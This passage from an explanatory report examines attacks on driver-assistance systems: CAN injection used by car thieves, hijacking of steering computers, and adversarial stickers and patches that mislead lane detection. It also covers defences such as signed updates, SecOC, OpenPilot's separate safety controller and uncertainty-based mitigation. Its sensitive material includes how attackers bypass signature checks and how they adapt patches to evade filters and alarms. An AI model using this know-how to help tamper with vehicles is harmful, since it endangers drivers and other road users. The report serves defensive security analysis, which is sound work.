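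Police often have less evidence. After a Tesla hit a patrol car on a closed California freeway in October 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that his statement was the main evidence that FSD was active, although the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

In another case, the status of the driver assistance system became public only through a later report. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, in August 2026. A Tesla crossed the grass median, hit a tree and continued into oncoming traffic, where it killed the driver of an SUV. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA, which Lambert matched to the crash, lists the system as "Verified Engaged." Nothing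 in his account suggests an attack, but police who attribute a crash to the driver have little reason to check the road for stickers meant to disrupt lane detection.

Carmakers must report a fatal crash to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but the published reports leave out much of what an outside investigator would need. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* reports that, for two fatal crashes, Tesla blacked out the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, reports that Tesla also holds the video of another fatal crash, in which a Model Y turned left with driver assistance on.

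The reports may also be incomplete. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA thought this could have led to under-reporting, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. A hijacking could also fall outside the 30-second rule, because an intruder may be able to control the steering even if the driver has not switched on the assistance system.

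A small sticker might therefore escape notice after a single crash, especially if the attacker removed it, and a projected line would leave nothing to find. Repeated incidents at one place are easier to spot. NHTSA noticed that several Teslas using FSD had failed to obey red lights at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and examined the problem with the state's transport authority and police. Tesla then acted to address it. Nobody attributed these incidents to sabotage, but markings that misled one car after another could produce a similar cluster.

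### Why thieves attack car networks

Thieves can use false CAN messages to drive a car away. Cybersecurity expert Ian Tabor found his parked Toyota RAV4 with body panels removed and a headlight exposed. Thieves took the car a few weeks later, according to SlashGear's *This Headlight Hack Makes Toyotas Easy Pickings For Thieves*.

Tabor searched the dark web and found theft tools advertised for 14 makes of car, for up to $5,400. The Drive's *Shadetree hackers are stealing cars by injecting code into headlight wiring* describes how he bought one of the tools and took it apart with Ken Tindell, chief technology officer of Canis Automotive Labs. They called the method CAN injection. Autoblog (2023) explains that thieves start at the headlight only because it offers the easiest connection to the CAN bus.

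The device then sends messages that make the car respond as if the key were present, Jalopnik's *Thieves Can Steal Modern Cars By Tapping Into A Headlight Wire* reports. Because CAN messages do not identify their sender, the thief can forge the message that signals to other ECUs that the key is valid, without copying the key itself.

These thefts show that criminals exploit weak CAN security outside the laboratory, but not that the same tools could steer a moving car. The thief connects a device to a parked car and has to imitate only a few messages. Steering a moving car may require access to another bus and a way to bypass the checks on steering messages.

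The motives differ too. A thief wants an undamaged car to sell or use, while someone who attacks the steering has no obvious way to profit, unless they demand money from the manufacturer or the victim. They might instead want to injure a particular person or spread fear. There are probably fewer potential attackers of this kind than car thieves, but their behaviour is harder to predict from past crime.

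Thieves don't need expertise to break into a car network, because skilled people build devices that do it and sell them. If attacks on steering ever became profitable, someone could sell tools for those too.

### Cars that entered opposing lanes without an attacker

Cars can end up in the wrong lane without anyone tampering with them. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), that covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. The file listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

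| What the car reportedly did with FSD on | Crash reports from Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to obey or correctly detect a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane for straight traffic | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints describe more than one failure, so the rows overlap. The complaints are also allegations, which NHTSA had not necessarily confirmed.

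By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Tesla asked for more time to answer some of the agency's questions because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand for relevant incidents. The agency extended the deadline for those answers to 23 February (NHTSA, 2026).

The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in September 2026, with no recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, which covers a case opened that October, mentions the investigation but no change in its status. A preliminary evaluation examines whether there may be a safety defect. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis when it has enough information to suggest that the problem may be real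 and significant. It took that step in March 2026 for the separate poor-visibility investigation.

These incidents matter for the dispute about the stickers because Tesla's main answer was that the driver can override the system. Some reports describe FSD moving into an opposing lane with little warning or chance for the driver to intervene. NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough time to respond, and Tesla's argument would be weaker if it found they did not.

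The incidents do not show that stickers would mislead FSD. An attack with road markings makes the system misperceive the road, but a car can also make a bad decision when it perceives the road correctly. Some cars apparently drove through a red light after stopping completely, so failure to detect the signal may not have been the cause. An error on an unaltered road also does not show how easily an attacker could cause the same error on purpose.

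These failures could, however, help an attacker avoid detection, because investigators who know that FSD sometimes enters opposing lanes might mistake a deliberate attack for the same defect. For now, ordinary failures are the better-documented danger. The file on them lists 23 injuries, while none of the records discussed here attributes an injury to either kind of attack.

### Would a saboteur choose an easier method?

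A saboteur could instead throw a heavy object onto the road. This takes no knowledge of lane detection or car networks, and it can endanger any car, whether or not a driver assistance system is on. An attentive driver may avoid the object, just as they may correct a swerve caused by stickers.

This is a strong reason not to expect many sticker attacks. Stickers may appeal to someone who wants to target one make of car or disguise the crash as a software error, but nobody has published how often they work.

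The argument is much weaker against a software attack that works from a distance. Someone who throws objects can attack only one place at a time, whereas a flaw shared by many connected cars could let an attacker reach them all. Elon Musk said at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 that the company had 1.7 million paying FSD customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). If just 1% of them were using the system at a given moment, it would be steering 17,000 cars.

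Tesla can change how those cars drive by sending them new software. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that version 15 went to a first group of customers in November, with a wide release planned for December. Tesla said this version upgraded every part of the driving network. An attacker who got altered software past code signing might reach a similar number of cars the same way. A gradual release might reveal the problem before most of the cars received the software, unless the attacker could also change the release schedule.

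Nobody in the published research has taken over the steering of a whole fleet. Even if such an attack is far less likely than an object on the road, it is worth preparing for because a single success could cause so much harm.

A large attack would be much harder to overlook than an isolated one. If thousands of cars swerved at about the same time, investigators would have good reason to suspect their shared software. The absence of any such event is strong evidence that nobody has carried out a large attack of this kind, but a few isolated attacks could be hidden among ordinary crashes.

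## What can stop a hijacked computer from turning the wheel?

To turn the wheel, an intruder has to find a service that responds to them, run their own code, keep it running, reach the steering network and send a command that the steering unit accepts. A carmaker can add a defense at each step. But an intruder who controls the computer that normally issues the steering commands has already got past most of these defenses. The remaining defense is a separate controller that limits how the car may steer.

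### Fewer exposed services

Switching off or restricting services blocks the intruder's entry. BMW did this in 2018 after Keen Security Lab broke into several of its models. Cai, Wang and Zhang describe the flaws in *0-days & Mitigations* (2019), where they also describe the repairs with BMW's security staff.

When an owner tapped "unlock" in BMW's phone app, the company's server woke the car with a text message. The car was then supposed to fetch the command over an encrypted connection, which confirmed that the command came from BMW. But the car's communication unit also accepted the command by text message, so someone with a fake base station could unlock the doors.

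BMW changed the cars' settings over the air to switch remote services off by default, even for owners who had paid for them. When an owner requests a service, the car now uses the encrypted connection to download settings that switch on only that service, and the server switches it off afterwards. The rest of the time, the car ignores forged text messages. BMW had introduced this and other measures worldwide by summer 2018, a few months after the lab's February report.

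A manufacturer can't close every service in a car with a browser or a phone app, but it can restrict what an intruder can do from a compromised program. After the 2016 attack, Tesla tightened the limits on its browser. According to Nie and colleagues, the browser could no longer look up information about other programs or run files from its own folder. Tesla's newer kernel also couldn't use data or code from an ordinary program's memory, which made kernel flaws much harder to exploit. The lab still bypassed these protections in 2017 by exploiting a flaw in the graphics driver.

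### Verified boot and signed updates

Signed updates prevent an intruder from installing altered software on an ECU, and verified boot, also called secure boot, prevents altered software from starting. For both, the manufacturer calculates a digital signature from the software with a private key it keeps secret, and the car checks the signature with a public key that can't produce new signatures. During verified boot, the chip checks the first program it loads against a value the factory fixed in the hardware. That program checks the next one, and so on until the car's applications are running.

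These measures make it harder for an intruder to keep access to the car's systems or reprogram the steering unit. They don't stop someone who exploits a flaw in genuine software while it runs, because the software was unaltered when the car checked it. A restart should remove this intruder, but they may be able to break in again the same way. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the car also has to refuse versions older than the one it already has.

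The car must run exactly the code it has checked. Cai and colleagues found a BMW diagnostic service that checked the signature on a file of commands and then executed the file. They opened two sessions at once over a cable and used the second to replace the file's contents just after the first session passed the check. The head unit then ran their commands with root privileges. The 2017 attack on the Tesla gateway and the voltage-drop attack on the Autopilot computer also bypassed the check instead of breaking the cryptography.

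### Separated networks

A gateway can keep an intruder in the infotainment system from reaching the steering by passing only a short list of approved messages. Diagnostic commands make that list hard to keep short because mechanics and remote services need to reach almost every ECU. Researchers used this diagnostic access to turn the wheel of a Nissan Leaf.

BMW's gateway checked diagnostic commands from the infotainment system and the communication unit against an approved list. Cai and colleagues got around it with standardized commands that restarted ECUs on other networks, and a single broadcast command could restart the whole vehicle. Most ECUs answered diagnostic commands even at normal driving speed, but the researchers could move the seat only below 6 km/h. They do not report turning the steering wheel.

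A speed check like the one for the seat still works if a forbidden command gets past the gateway, because the receiving ECU applies it. But the check depends on the ECU receiving the true speed, and in 2016 the researchers who had reprogrammed Tesla's gateway could block the car's speed messages.

Separation has a more basic limit in a car with lane centering, because the Autopilot computer needs a route to the steering unit. An intruder who controls that computer can use the same route, as the gamepad test showed.

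### Authenticated messages

Message authentication blocks an intruder who has reached the right network but doesn't control the genuine sender. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that develops software standards, specifies a method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). The sending and receiving ECUs share a secret key *K*. For each message, the sender calculates a message authentication code:

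code = MAC(*K*, identifier, data, freshness value)

Nobody can practically calculate the right code without the key. The freshness value is a counter or timestamp that increases with each message. The receiver recalculates the code with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the codes differ or the freshness value is not newer than the last one it accepted.

Suppose the Autopilot computer sends "2° left" with counter value 501. An intruder in the media player can change this to "20° left" but can't produce the matching code. If they record the original message and send it again, the steering unit rejects it because it has already accepted number 501.

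A classic CAN message holds only 8 bytes, and one standard SecOC setting uses half of them for authentication, with 24 bits for a shortened code and 8 for part of the counter. An intruder who guessed at random would succeed on average once in 2²⁴ attempts, or about 16.8 million. At 100 attempts per second, that would take about two days and produce one accepted message, which could move the steering only slightly.

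SecOC is therefore a strong defence against devices like the ones thieves connect behind a headlight, as long as the device doesn't have the key. It fails against an intruder who controls the Autopilot computer, because that computer must be able to produce valid codes, and authentication doesn't check whether a command is safe. The manufacturer can prevent the intruder from copying the key by storing it in a separate security module that calculates the codes without revealing the key. However, the module will still calculate a valid code for any angle the computer gives it, including a false one like those in the gamepad test.

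### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system looks for messages that don't fit the normal traffic. The simplest kind counts messages. If the steering message normally arrives every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times per second, a count of 200 would suggest that somebody is adding forged ones. Other detectors compare small differences in timing or voltage between senders. These methods suit attacks that add forged messages to the genuine ones, as in the Jeep attack.

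They would probably have missed the gamepad attack, which changed only the steering angle in genuine messages. A detector could compare that angle with the lane ahead, but it would need its own source of lane data, such as a separate camera, because the intruder can also falsify lane data from the hijacked computer.

The car also has to respond to an alarm, which is risky because the alarm may be false. If a message is sent 100 times per second, or 360,000 times an hour, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would raise about 3.6 false alarms an hour from this message alone. Switching off the steering assistance each time would be dangerous. Detection may be more useful to the manufacturer, which can compare reports from many cars and fix the flaw behind them.

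### OpenPilot's separate safety controller

OpenPilot, for example, limits steering with a separate controller, a small board called the panda. The main computer runs the neural network and plans the steering, but its commands have to pass through the panda to reach the car's CAN bus.

*opendbc*, the documentation of the software that connects OpenPilot to different cars, explains that the board starts up sending nothing and waits until the system selects a safety mode. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the board then allows control messages only after the driver turns on cruise control, and blocks them again as soon as the driver brakes or cancels cruise control. The board applies this rule itself, whatever the main computer requests.

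The board also limits how quickly the car can change direction. *Safety*, published by OpenPilot's developer comma.ai, states that it takes 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move the car 1 metre sideways. An older description, *openpilot Safety*, states that in Toyotas the steering torque, the turning force on the steering column, took at least 1.5 seconds to rise from zero to its maximum. The board also kept the requested torque close to what the motor was delivering. As a second limit, Toyota's own steering unit ignored requests above the maximum. Honda's steering unit allowed so little torque that no message could jerk the wheel.

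comma.ai designed these rules so that developers could change the neural network or the main computer's software without making the car dangerous. The same design should restrict an intruder who has taken over the main computer, since the board treats a malicious command like a faulty one. But comma.ai's documents describe protection against errors and do not report a test against an intruder.

The board's own firmware is the obvious target. Official versions leave out a mode that lets every message through, but owners can build and install a version that includes it. If a hijacked main computer could install that version, the limits would no longer apply, so a controller like this needs signed firmware too. It also needs few flaws, which is easier to achieve in a small program. OpenPilot's developers require automated tests to run every line of the safety code, and they test the rules separately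 for each supported type of car, checks that nobody could do on a large neural network.

### How far can a car move within the limits?

A steering limit must allow enough steering for bends, so it also allows an intruder some steering. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment in many countries, limits sideways acceleration during lane centering to 3 m/s², according to *UN R79* (2020) in GlobalAutoRegs, a register of vehicle rules. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* gives the regulation's limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration builds up, as 0.5 g per second, or about 4.9 m/s³. A regulatory clause in Law Insider, a database of legal texts, similarly limits average jerk over any half second to 5 m/s³. iTeh Standards' *Intelligent transport systems* gives 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³ as example values for ISO 11270, the lane-keeping standard that OpenPilot follows.

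The UN's vehicle forum adopted a major revision of the regulation in March 2026. The changes listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* do not include the section on lane centering, so both limits appear current.

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. It has 0.85 metres on each side. If an intruder suddenly steers at the maximum sideways acceleration *a*, the car moves

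*y* = ½ *a* *t*²

in *t* seconds. With *a* = 3 m/s² and *y* = 0.85 metres, it reaches the line in √(2 × 0.85 / 3), or about 0.75 seconds.

The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ delays this a little, because the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 3 m/s². By then the car has moved 0.18 metres and is travelling sideways at 0.9 m/s. It covers the remaining 0.67 metres in another 0.43 seconds, so it reaches the line after about 1.0 seconds.

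The table compares these results with those for a car limited only by the grip of its tyres, assumed here to be 8 m/s² on a dry road. The last column uses 1.27 seconds, the average time drivers supervising a Level 2 system took to steer after a gust of wind.

| Sideways acceleration | Time to reach the line | Distance moved sideways in 1.27 s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² immediately | 0.46 s | 6.5 m |
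| 3 m/s² immediately | 0.75 s | 2.4 m |
| 3 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 1.03 s | 1.5 m |

In all three cases, the car crosses the line before the driver starts to steer. With both limits, it is about 0.6 metres over the line at that point, while the car without them has moved almost two lanes. The driver has a good chance of recovering from 0.6 metres on an empty road, but the limits may not prevent a collision if a truck is alongside.

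The calculation assumes a straight road, no delay in the steering motor and a car that stays parallel to the lane. A real car turns as it drifts, so its front corner crosses the line sooner. The jerk limit applies to an average, so a car would still meet it if its acceleration could jump to 2.5 m/s² at once and to 3 m/s² half a second later. That car would reach the line in about 0.8 seconds. If a car needs 2 m/s² to follow a bend and the intruder steers the other way at 3 m/s², the car accelerates away from the middle of its lane at 5 m/s² and could reach the line in less than 0.6 seconds.

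A looser limit would leave even less time. An association for electric vehicles proposed letting systems exceed 3 m/s² by up to 40% for two seconds, to cope with bends that tighten unexpectedly. At 4.2 m/s², the car in the example would reach the line in 0.64 seconds instead of 0.75. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Netherlands opposed the proposal and its sponsors withdrew it.

A tighter limit would give drivers more time but make lane centering fail in more bends. An intruder could also stay under it and still steer the car out of its lane, which takes only about 2.4 seconds at 0.3 m/s², a tenth of the current limit. This is possible because the limit restricts how hard the car steers, not which way. In simulated drives, the patches designed to look like dirt likewise caused OpenPilot to reach the edge of the lane without exceeding its limits.

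A limit in the regulation restrains an intruder only if something other than the hijacked computer enforces it, and that controller needs a reliable speed reading. For a car with wheelbase *L* at speed *v*, the largest angle of the front wheels that keeps the sideways acceleration below *a* is roughly

angle ≈ *a* × *L* / *v*²

With a wheelbase of 2.9 metres, the steering limit is about 5° at 36 km/h but only 0.55° at 108 km/h. If an intruder sent the controller a speed of 36 km/h when the car was doing 108, the controller would allow nine times as much steering as it should. The controller should therefore measure the speed with its own sensors or accept only authenticated speed messages. Authentication works here because the wheel speeds come from a different ECU, which the intruder may not control.

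### When the driver takes the wheel

In most cars, a steering column connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so a driver can resist the steering motor by force. Under Regulation No. 79, drivers should be able to override steering assistance at any time. For emergency steering functions, UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, limits the force needed to override them to 50 newtons, about the force needed to hold up 5 kilograms.

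That figure describes a system that works as designed. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* warns that "Cars can overpower humans," and steering motors often supply much more force for parking than for motorway driving. An intruder who could use parking force at high speed might overpower the driver. A torque limit therefore slows the swerve and keeps the motor weak enough for the driver to overcome.

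The driver's ability to override the steering also depends on which computer detects the resistance. If the steering unit measures the force on the wheel and yields on its own, the override works even when an intruder controls the Autopilot computer. If the Autopilot computer makes that decision, the intruder can ignore the driver. OpenPilot avoids this problem for the brake pedal because the separate board reads the pedal signal and blocks the steering commands.

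In a steer-by-wire car, no steering column transmits the driver's force to the front wheels. Sensors measure how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and a motor moves the front wheels to match. However hard the driver pulls, the steering unit receives only a signal, so the driver can override the assistance system only if the unit's software gives that signal priority. Manufacturers can duplicate the sensors, motors and power supplies so that one broken part doesn't disable the steering. This duplication gives much less protection against an intruder if both copies run the same software, because they share its flaws. The UN forum clarified the rules for such steering systems in an amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

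Some driverless cars have no steering wheel, and the March 2026 revision allows authorities to approve them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Blocking suspicious commands isn't enough in these cars, because a driverless car that stops steering in a bend leaves the road. OpenPilot's developers can treat doing nothing as a safe option because a driver is there to steer.

The car's independent controller would have to steer and brake the car to a stop by itself, using sensors and connections that the hijacked computer can't influence. This requires far more software than enforcing a simple limit, so the controller is harder to test and more likely to contain flaws. A remote operator could also order the car to stop, but the command would have to arrive over a wireless connection, and someone who broke into the operator's system might be able to stop a whole fleet.

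## How can lane perception be protected?

Steering limits slow a swerve, but the car still follows the false lane. To prevent that, the car has to avoid detecting the false lane, reject it after comparing it with other evidence, or steer cautiously when the detection looks doubtful. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on recorded drives and in simulators.

### Filtering the camera image

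The simplest defence changes the image before it reaches the lane detector, so the developer doesn't have to retrain anything. Sato and colleagues tested five such filters against their road patch.

| Filter | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail |
| Bit-depth reduction | Uses fewer levels of brightness |
| Gaussian noise | Adds small random changes to every pixel |
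| Median blurring | Replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours |
| Autoencoder | Compresses the image with a neural network and rebuilds it |

Tests of five filters, each at several strengths, measured how often the patch succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane on the same roads without a patch. At strong enough settings, every filter stopped some attacks but also made the car leave its lane in normal driving. At settings where the car always stayed in its lane without a patch, the patch still succeeded in 99% to 100% of scenarios for each filter.

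Bit-depth reduction can remove small changes to an image but leave larger ones. Suppose it reduces 256 levels of brightness to 16, so that all values from 112 to 127 become the same. The attacker changed each pixel in the panda picture by about one of the original 256 levels, so most of those changes would disappear. The stains on the road patch are bright enough for a person to see, so they can span several of the 16 levels and remain after filtering. A filter coarse enough to merge the stains with the asphalt would also merge faded lane paint with it.

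### Training on difficult images

Adversarial training exposes the network to attacks while it learns. In each round, a program searches for the small change to a training image that causes the largest error, and then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with no pixel of δ larger than ε

Here δ is the change the program adds, and the other symbols mean the same as in the formula for the panda picture. The network learns to withstand changes up to size ε, but it may still fail on larger ones, such as a visible stain.

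Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, measured how this training affects accuracy on roads without an attacker. They used a driving simulator to create images with 14 kinds of natural disturbance, including shadows, tyre marks and reflections. These disturbances lowered the accuracy of five ordinary lane detectors by 5.37 percentage points on average, and shadows alone lowered it by 7.39 points. The researchers then applied adversarial training to two of the detectors, whose accuracy on the disturbed images was on average 1.45% lower than with ordinary training.

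The researchers got better results by taking images in which the detector had performed badly, cutting out the areas it had wrongly concentrated on, and blending them into other training images. The detector could then learn that a fence's shadow, for example, is not a lane line. This raised accuracy by 3.76%, while most of the other methods they compared raised it by less than 1.5%.

None of these figures measures how well the detectors would work against an attacker, who can choose the shape and position that mislead a detector most. Zhang and colleagues drove a real car with an unreleased assistance system through misleading shadows, and it steered noticeably off course, but that drive did not test the defence.

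*Tricking Lane Detection*, the pre-publication version of the 2021 sticker study by Jing and colleagues, suggests training networks against stickers by adding images of them to the training data. But a network that learns to ignore fragments of lines may miss more of the worn and broken lines that Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected Tesla had trained its network to recognize.

### Attackers who know the defence

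An attacker who buys the victim's model of car to study its lane detector also gets any defence the manufacturer has added. The attacker can then search for a marking that works against both the detector and the defence.

An attacker designing the road patch can insert the filter into the simulated drive, just before the image reaches OpenPilot. The program that designs the patch will then favour stains that survive the filter. If the filter adds random noise, the program can average its results over many random samples. If the filter has no useful gradient, the attacker can design the patch using a smooth approximation of the filter or a search that needs no gradient.

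The swarm search for stickers is even easier to adapt. If the car has an alarm for suspicious lanes, the attacker can set a marking's score to zero whenever the alarm sounds. The search will then look for the faintest marking that creates a lane without setting off the alarm.

A test that uses only old attacks is weak evidence that a new defence works. Researchers should redesign the attack with full knowledge of the defence, then report how often it succeeds and how large and visible the marking has become. A defence that an expert can still defeat may be worth having if it forces the attacker to replace a strip 1 cm wide with a marking that a driver would notice.

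### Checking the lane against other evidence

A car can also check the detector's output against other information before relying on it. Some checks use only the detected lane itself. *Tricking Lane Detection* proposes rejecting lines that are unusually small or turn too sharply. Tesla's 2018 software already did something similar. According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, it strictly checked important parameters of its virtual map to prevent incorrect detections, but the false lane passed the checks.

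Other checks need a second source of information. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes one for cars with a stored map, designed to expose false satellite positions. The car calculates its distance from the middle of the lane in two ways, once from its position on the map and once from the detected lines. A single disagreement could be an ordinary error, so the method adds up the disagreements over time:

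*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*r*ᵢ| − *b*)

Here *r*ᵢ is the difference between the two distances at step *i*, and *b* is an allowance for normal errors. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold.

Suppose *b* is 0.3 metres and the threshold is 1 metre. If the two distances differ by 0.8 metres at each step, *S* rises to 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and the alarm sounds at the third step. If they differ by only 0.25 metres, *S* stays at zero. An attacker who knows *b* can keep the difference just below it, and 0.3 metres is enough to bring the Toyota in the patch studies to the edge of a narrow local lane. A smaller *b* would catch such attacks but cause more false alarms, which Sato and colleagues expect from noisy satellite and motion sensors and from the detector's everyday mistakes.

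The same comparison could expose a false lane, since the formula measures only the disagreement between the map position and the detected lane. It doesn't show which of the two is wrong, so the car needs a third source to decide which one to follow.

The second source must also be hard to falsify along with the first. A stored map meets this condition fairly well. Lou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on map data required access to the servers behind it, which is much harder to get than access to a road. A map that the car builds from its own cameras does not meet the condition, because the false line can appear in it too.

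LiDAR provides its own light and can detect lane paint by how strongly it reflects the laser. Shaped sunlight and projected lines should therefore not affect it, since they change only the camera image. Stickers and patches are real surfaces, so whether they fool LiDAR depends on how they reflect the laser. In their study of the road patch, Sato and colleagues priced a LiDAR for automated driving at $4,000 or more and considered maps more feasible for Level 2 cars, though Tesla had called detailed maps a "non-scalable approach."

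### Which checks would have rejected the stickers?

In the 2019 test, the car first mistook the stickers for its right-hand line. Halfway across, it mistook the centre line of the road ahead for its right-hand line. The table applies each check to both moments, assuming cars drive on the right. The answers are deductions from the lab's description, not test results.

| Check | Entering the crossing | Halfway across |
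|---|---|---|
| Size of the marking | Could reject the stickers as too small for lane paint | Accepts the centre line, which is real |
| Lane width | Has no second line to measure from | Accepts the oncoming lane, which has a normal width |
| Angle or curvature | Rejects the line only if it turns sharply | Accepts a lane that runs straight ahead |
| Paths of other cars | Rejects the line if a car ahead drives straight across | Rejects the lane if an oncoming car is using it |
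| Map drawn from the car's own cameras | Accepts the line, which is already in the map | Accepts the lane for the same reason |
| Stored map of the lanes | Rejects the line if the car knows its position accurately | Rejects the lane on the same condition |
| LiDAR | May accept the stickers if they reflect like paint | Accepts the centre line |
| Direction of traffic | Rejects the line if the car can see that it leads to the wrong side of the centre line ahead | Rejects the lane, because the centre line is on the wrong side |

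The size check has to measure the marking in the camera image, because the detector turns a few squares into a complete line in its output. An attacker can get past this check with wider stickers, though drivers are more likely to notice them.

Angle is a weak criterion at a crossing. A car that moves 3.5 metres sideways over 20 metres turns by only about 10° on average, and some real crossings require a similar shift because the roads on either side do not line up.

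The stored map would work only with precise positioning. Ordinary satellite positioning can be off by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so it may not show which side of the road the car is on. The method that adds up disagreements might not help here either, because it depends on lane markings. Its developers switch it off where lanes split or merge because lines there are often missing or misread, and a crossing without lines has the same problem.

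The most useful check in this case is the direction of traffic, which Tencent Keen Security Lab recommended. At least in the 2021 test, the car had the information it needed, because it correctly recognized the centre line on its left before the crossing. A rule that the centre line may not move from the car's left to its right would have rejected the oncoming lane even on an empty road. However, the rule might have done so only after the swerve had begun, and it would not protect a car from a false lane that leads off the right-hand side of the road.

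A car that rejects a lane still has to steer. At an unmarked crossing with no other line to follow, it could hold its previous course, slow down or use the map. *Tricking Lane Detection* recommends warning the driver early and switching off Autosteer, which helps only if the driver has enough time to take over.

### Steering cautiously when the detector is unsure

A car may be able to detect that something is unusual even if it can't determine whether a lane is false. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence for OpenPilot based on this idea.

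OpenPilot's network outputs a left line, a right line and a predicted path, with a confidence score for each line. The planner averages all three and gives less weight to a line with low confidence. Near a road patch, confidence in both lines drops sharply, so the planner relies more on the predicted path. But the patch bends that path too, so the car still drifts out of its lane.

Jiao and colleagues used the drop in confidence as an alarm. When confidence falls below a threshold, their system takes these steps:

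1. It looks back over the last seven outputs, which cover 0.35 seconds, and uses the one with the highest confidence.
2. It estimates how uncertain each point on the lines is. Part of the estimate comes from the network itself. The rest comes from running the network 20 times with a random fifth of the units in some layers switched off, and measuring how much the results vary.
3. It moves each line inwards by its uncertainty. If the left line appears 1.8 metres to the left with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, the system treats it as 1.3 metres away.
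4. It plans a path between the two adjusted lines and gives more weight to the more certain one. If the total uncertainty is 30 on the left and 10 on the right, the left line gets a weight of 25% and the right line 75%.
5. It combines this path with OpenPilot's original one, which counts for less the lower the confidence is, and slows the car down.

Uncertainty grows with distance, so the adjusted lines usually meet ahead of the car and enclose a triangular area. In Jiao and colleagues' example, the attack bent the original path to the left but did not bend this area that way.

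The researchers report that the defence reduced the car's sideways movement by 55% to 90%. In a driving simulator at 72 km/h, with patches in different positions and with different amounts of staining, the original OpenPilot strayed by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the defence. On a recorded highway drive, the defence reduced a deviation of more than 1.5 metres by about 67%, to roughly half a metre.

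By the limits used in the patch studies, all of these attacks would fail on a highway (limit 0.735 metres), but some would succeed on a narrow local lane (0.285 metres).

The patches in these tests were not designed to defeat the defence. An attacker who knew about it could add a term to the design program to keep the confidence score above the threshold. It is an open question whether such a patch would still steer the car out of its lane. The attacker could also exploit the alarm. The system brakes as hard as it is allowed to when confidence is low and the car is going too fast, so any marking that only confuses the detector might cause sudden braking in traffic.

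Worn paint or heavy rain might trigger the same reaction. Jiao and colleagues report that the car stayed in the middle of its lane on the recorded drive without a patch, but they give no false-alarm rate and did not test the system on a moving car.

The defence might not help with the stickers. Tesla's detector reported the false lane from three painted squares with high confidence, so a system that becomes cautious only when confidence drops would not have reacted.

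### When the false lane reaches the steering

If all these defences fail, the driver, the steering limits and the emergency brake may still prevent an accident. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated these safeguards with OpenPilot 0.9.7. They changed the curve that its network set for the car to follow, by an amount based on the earlier patch studies, rather than showing the system a patch. Without safeguards, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every simulated drive.

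| Safeguards switched on | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 48% |
| Driver and limits on commands | 46% |
| Driver, limits and an emergency brake with its own sensor | 53% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 41% |
| Replacement controller trained on normal driving | 40% |

The first two rows differ by only three drives out of 120, so the limits made no clear difference. The driver's reaction time mattered more. A driver who reacted within 1 second prevented 78% of accidents, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. One combination of safeguards prevented 47% of accidents on a dry road but only 18% on a simulated icy road.

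The replacement controller took over when its commands had differed from OpenPilot's for long enough, measured by the same kind of running total as in the map check. Chen and colleagues gave it correct lane positions from an assumed second sensor, but it still failed in 60% of drives, so independent evidence of lane position is of limited use if the controller steers poorly.

The emergency brake probably wouldn't prevent lane departures on an empty road. Every simulated drive included a slower vehicle ahead, and the brake prevented lane departures because the car was closing in on it. The brake also activated very early. Under the researchers' formula, a car traveling at 50 mph (80 km/h) would start braking 5.9 seconds before a collision. By contrast, the real Camry's emergency brake never activated in the road patch study.

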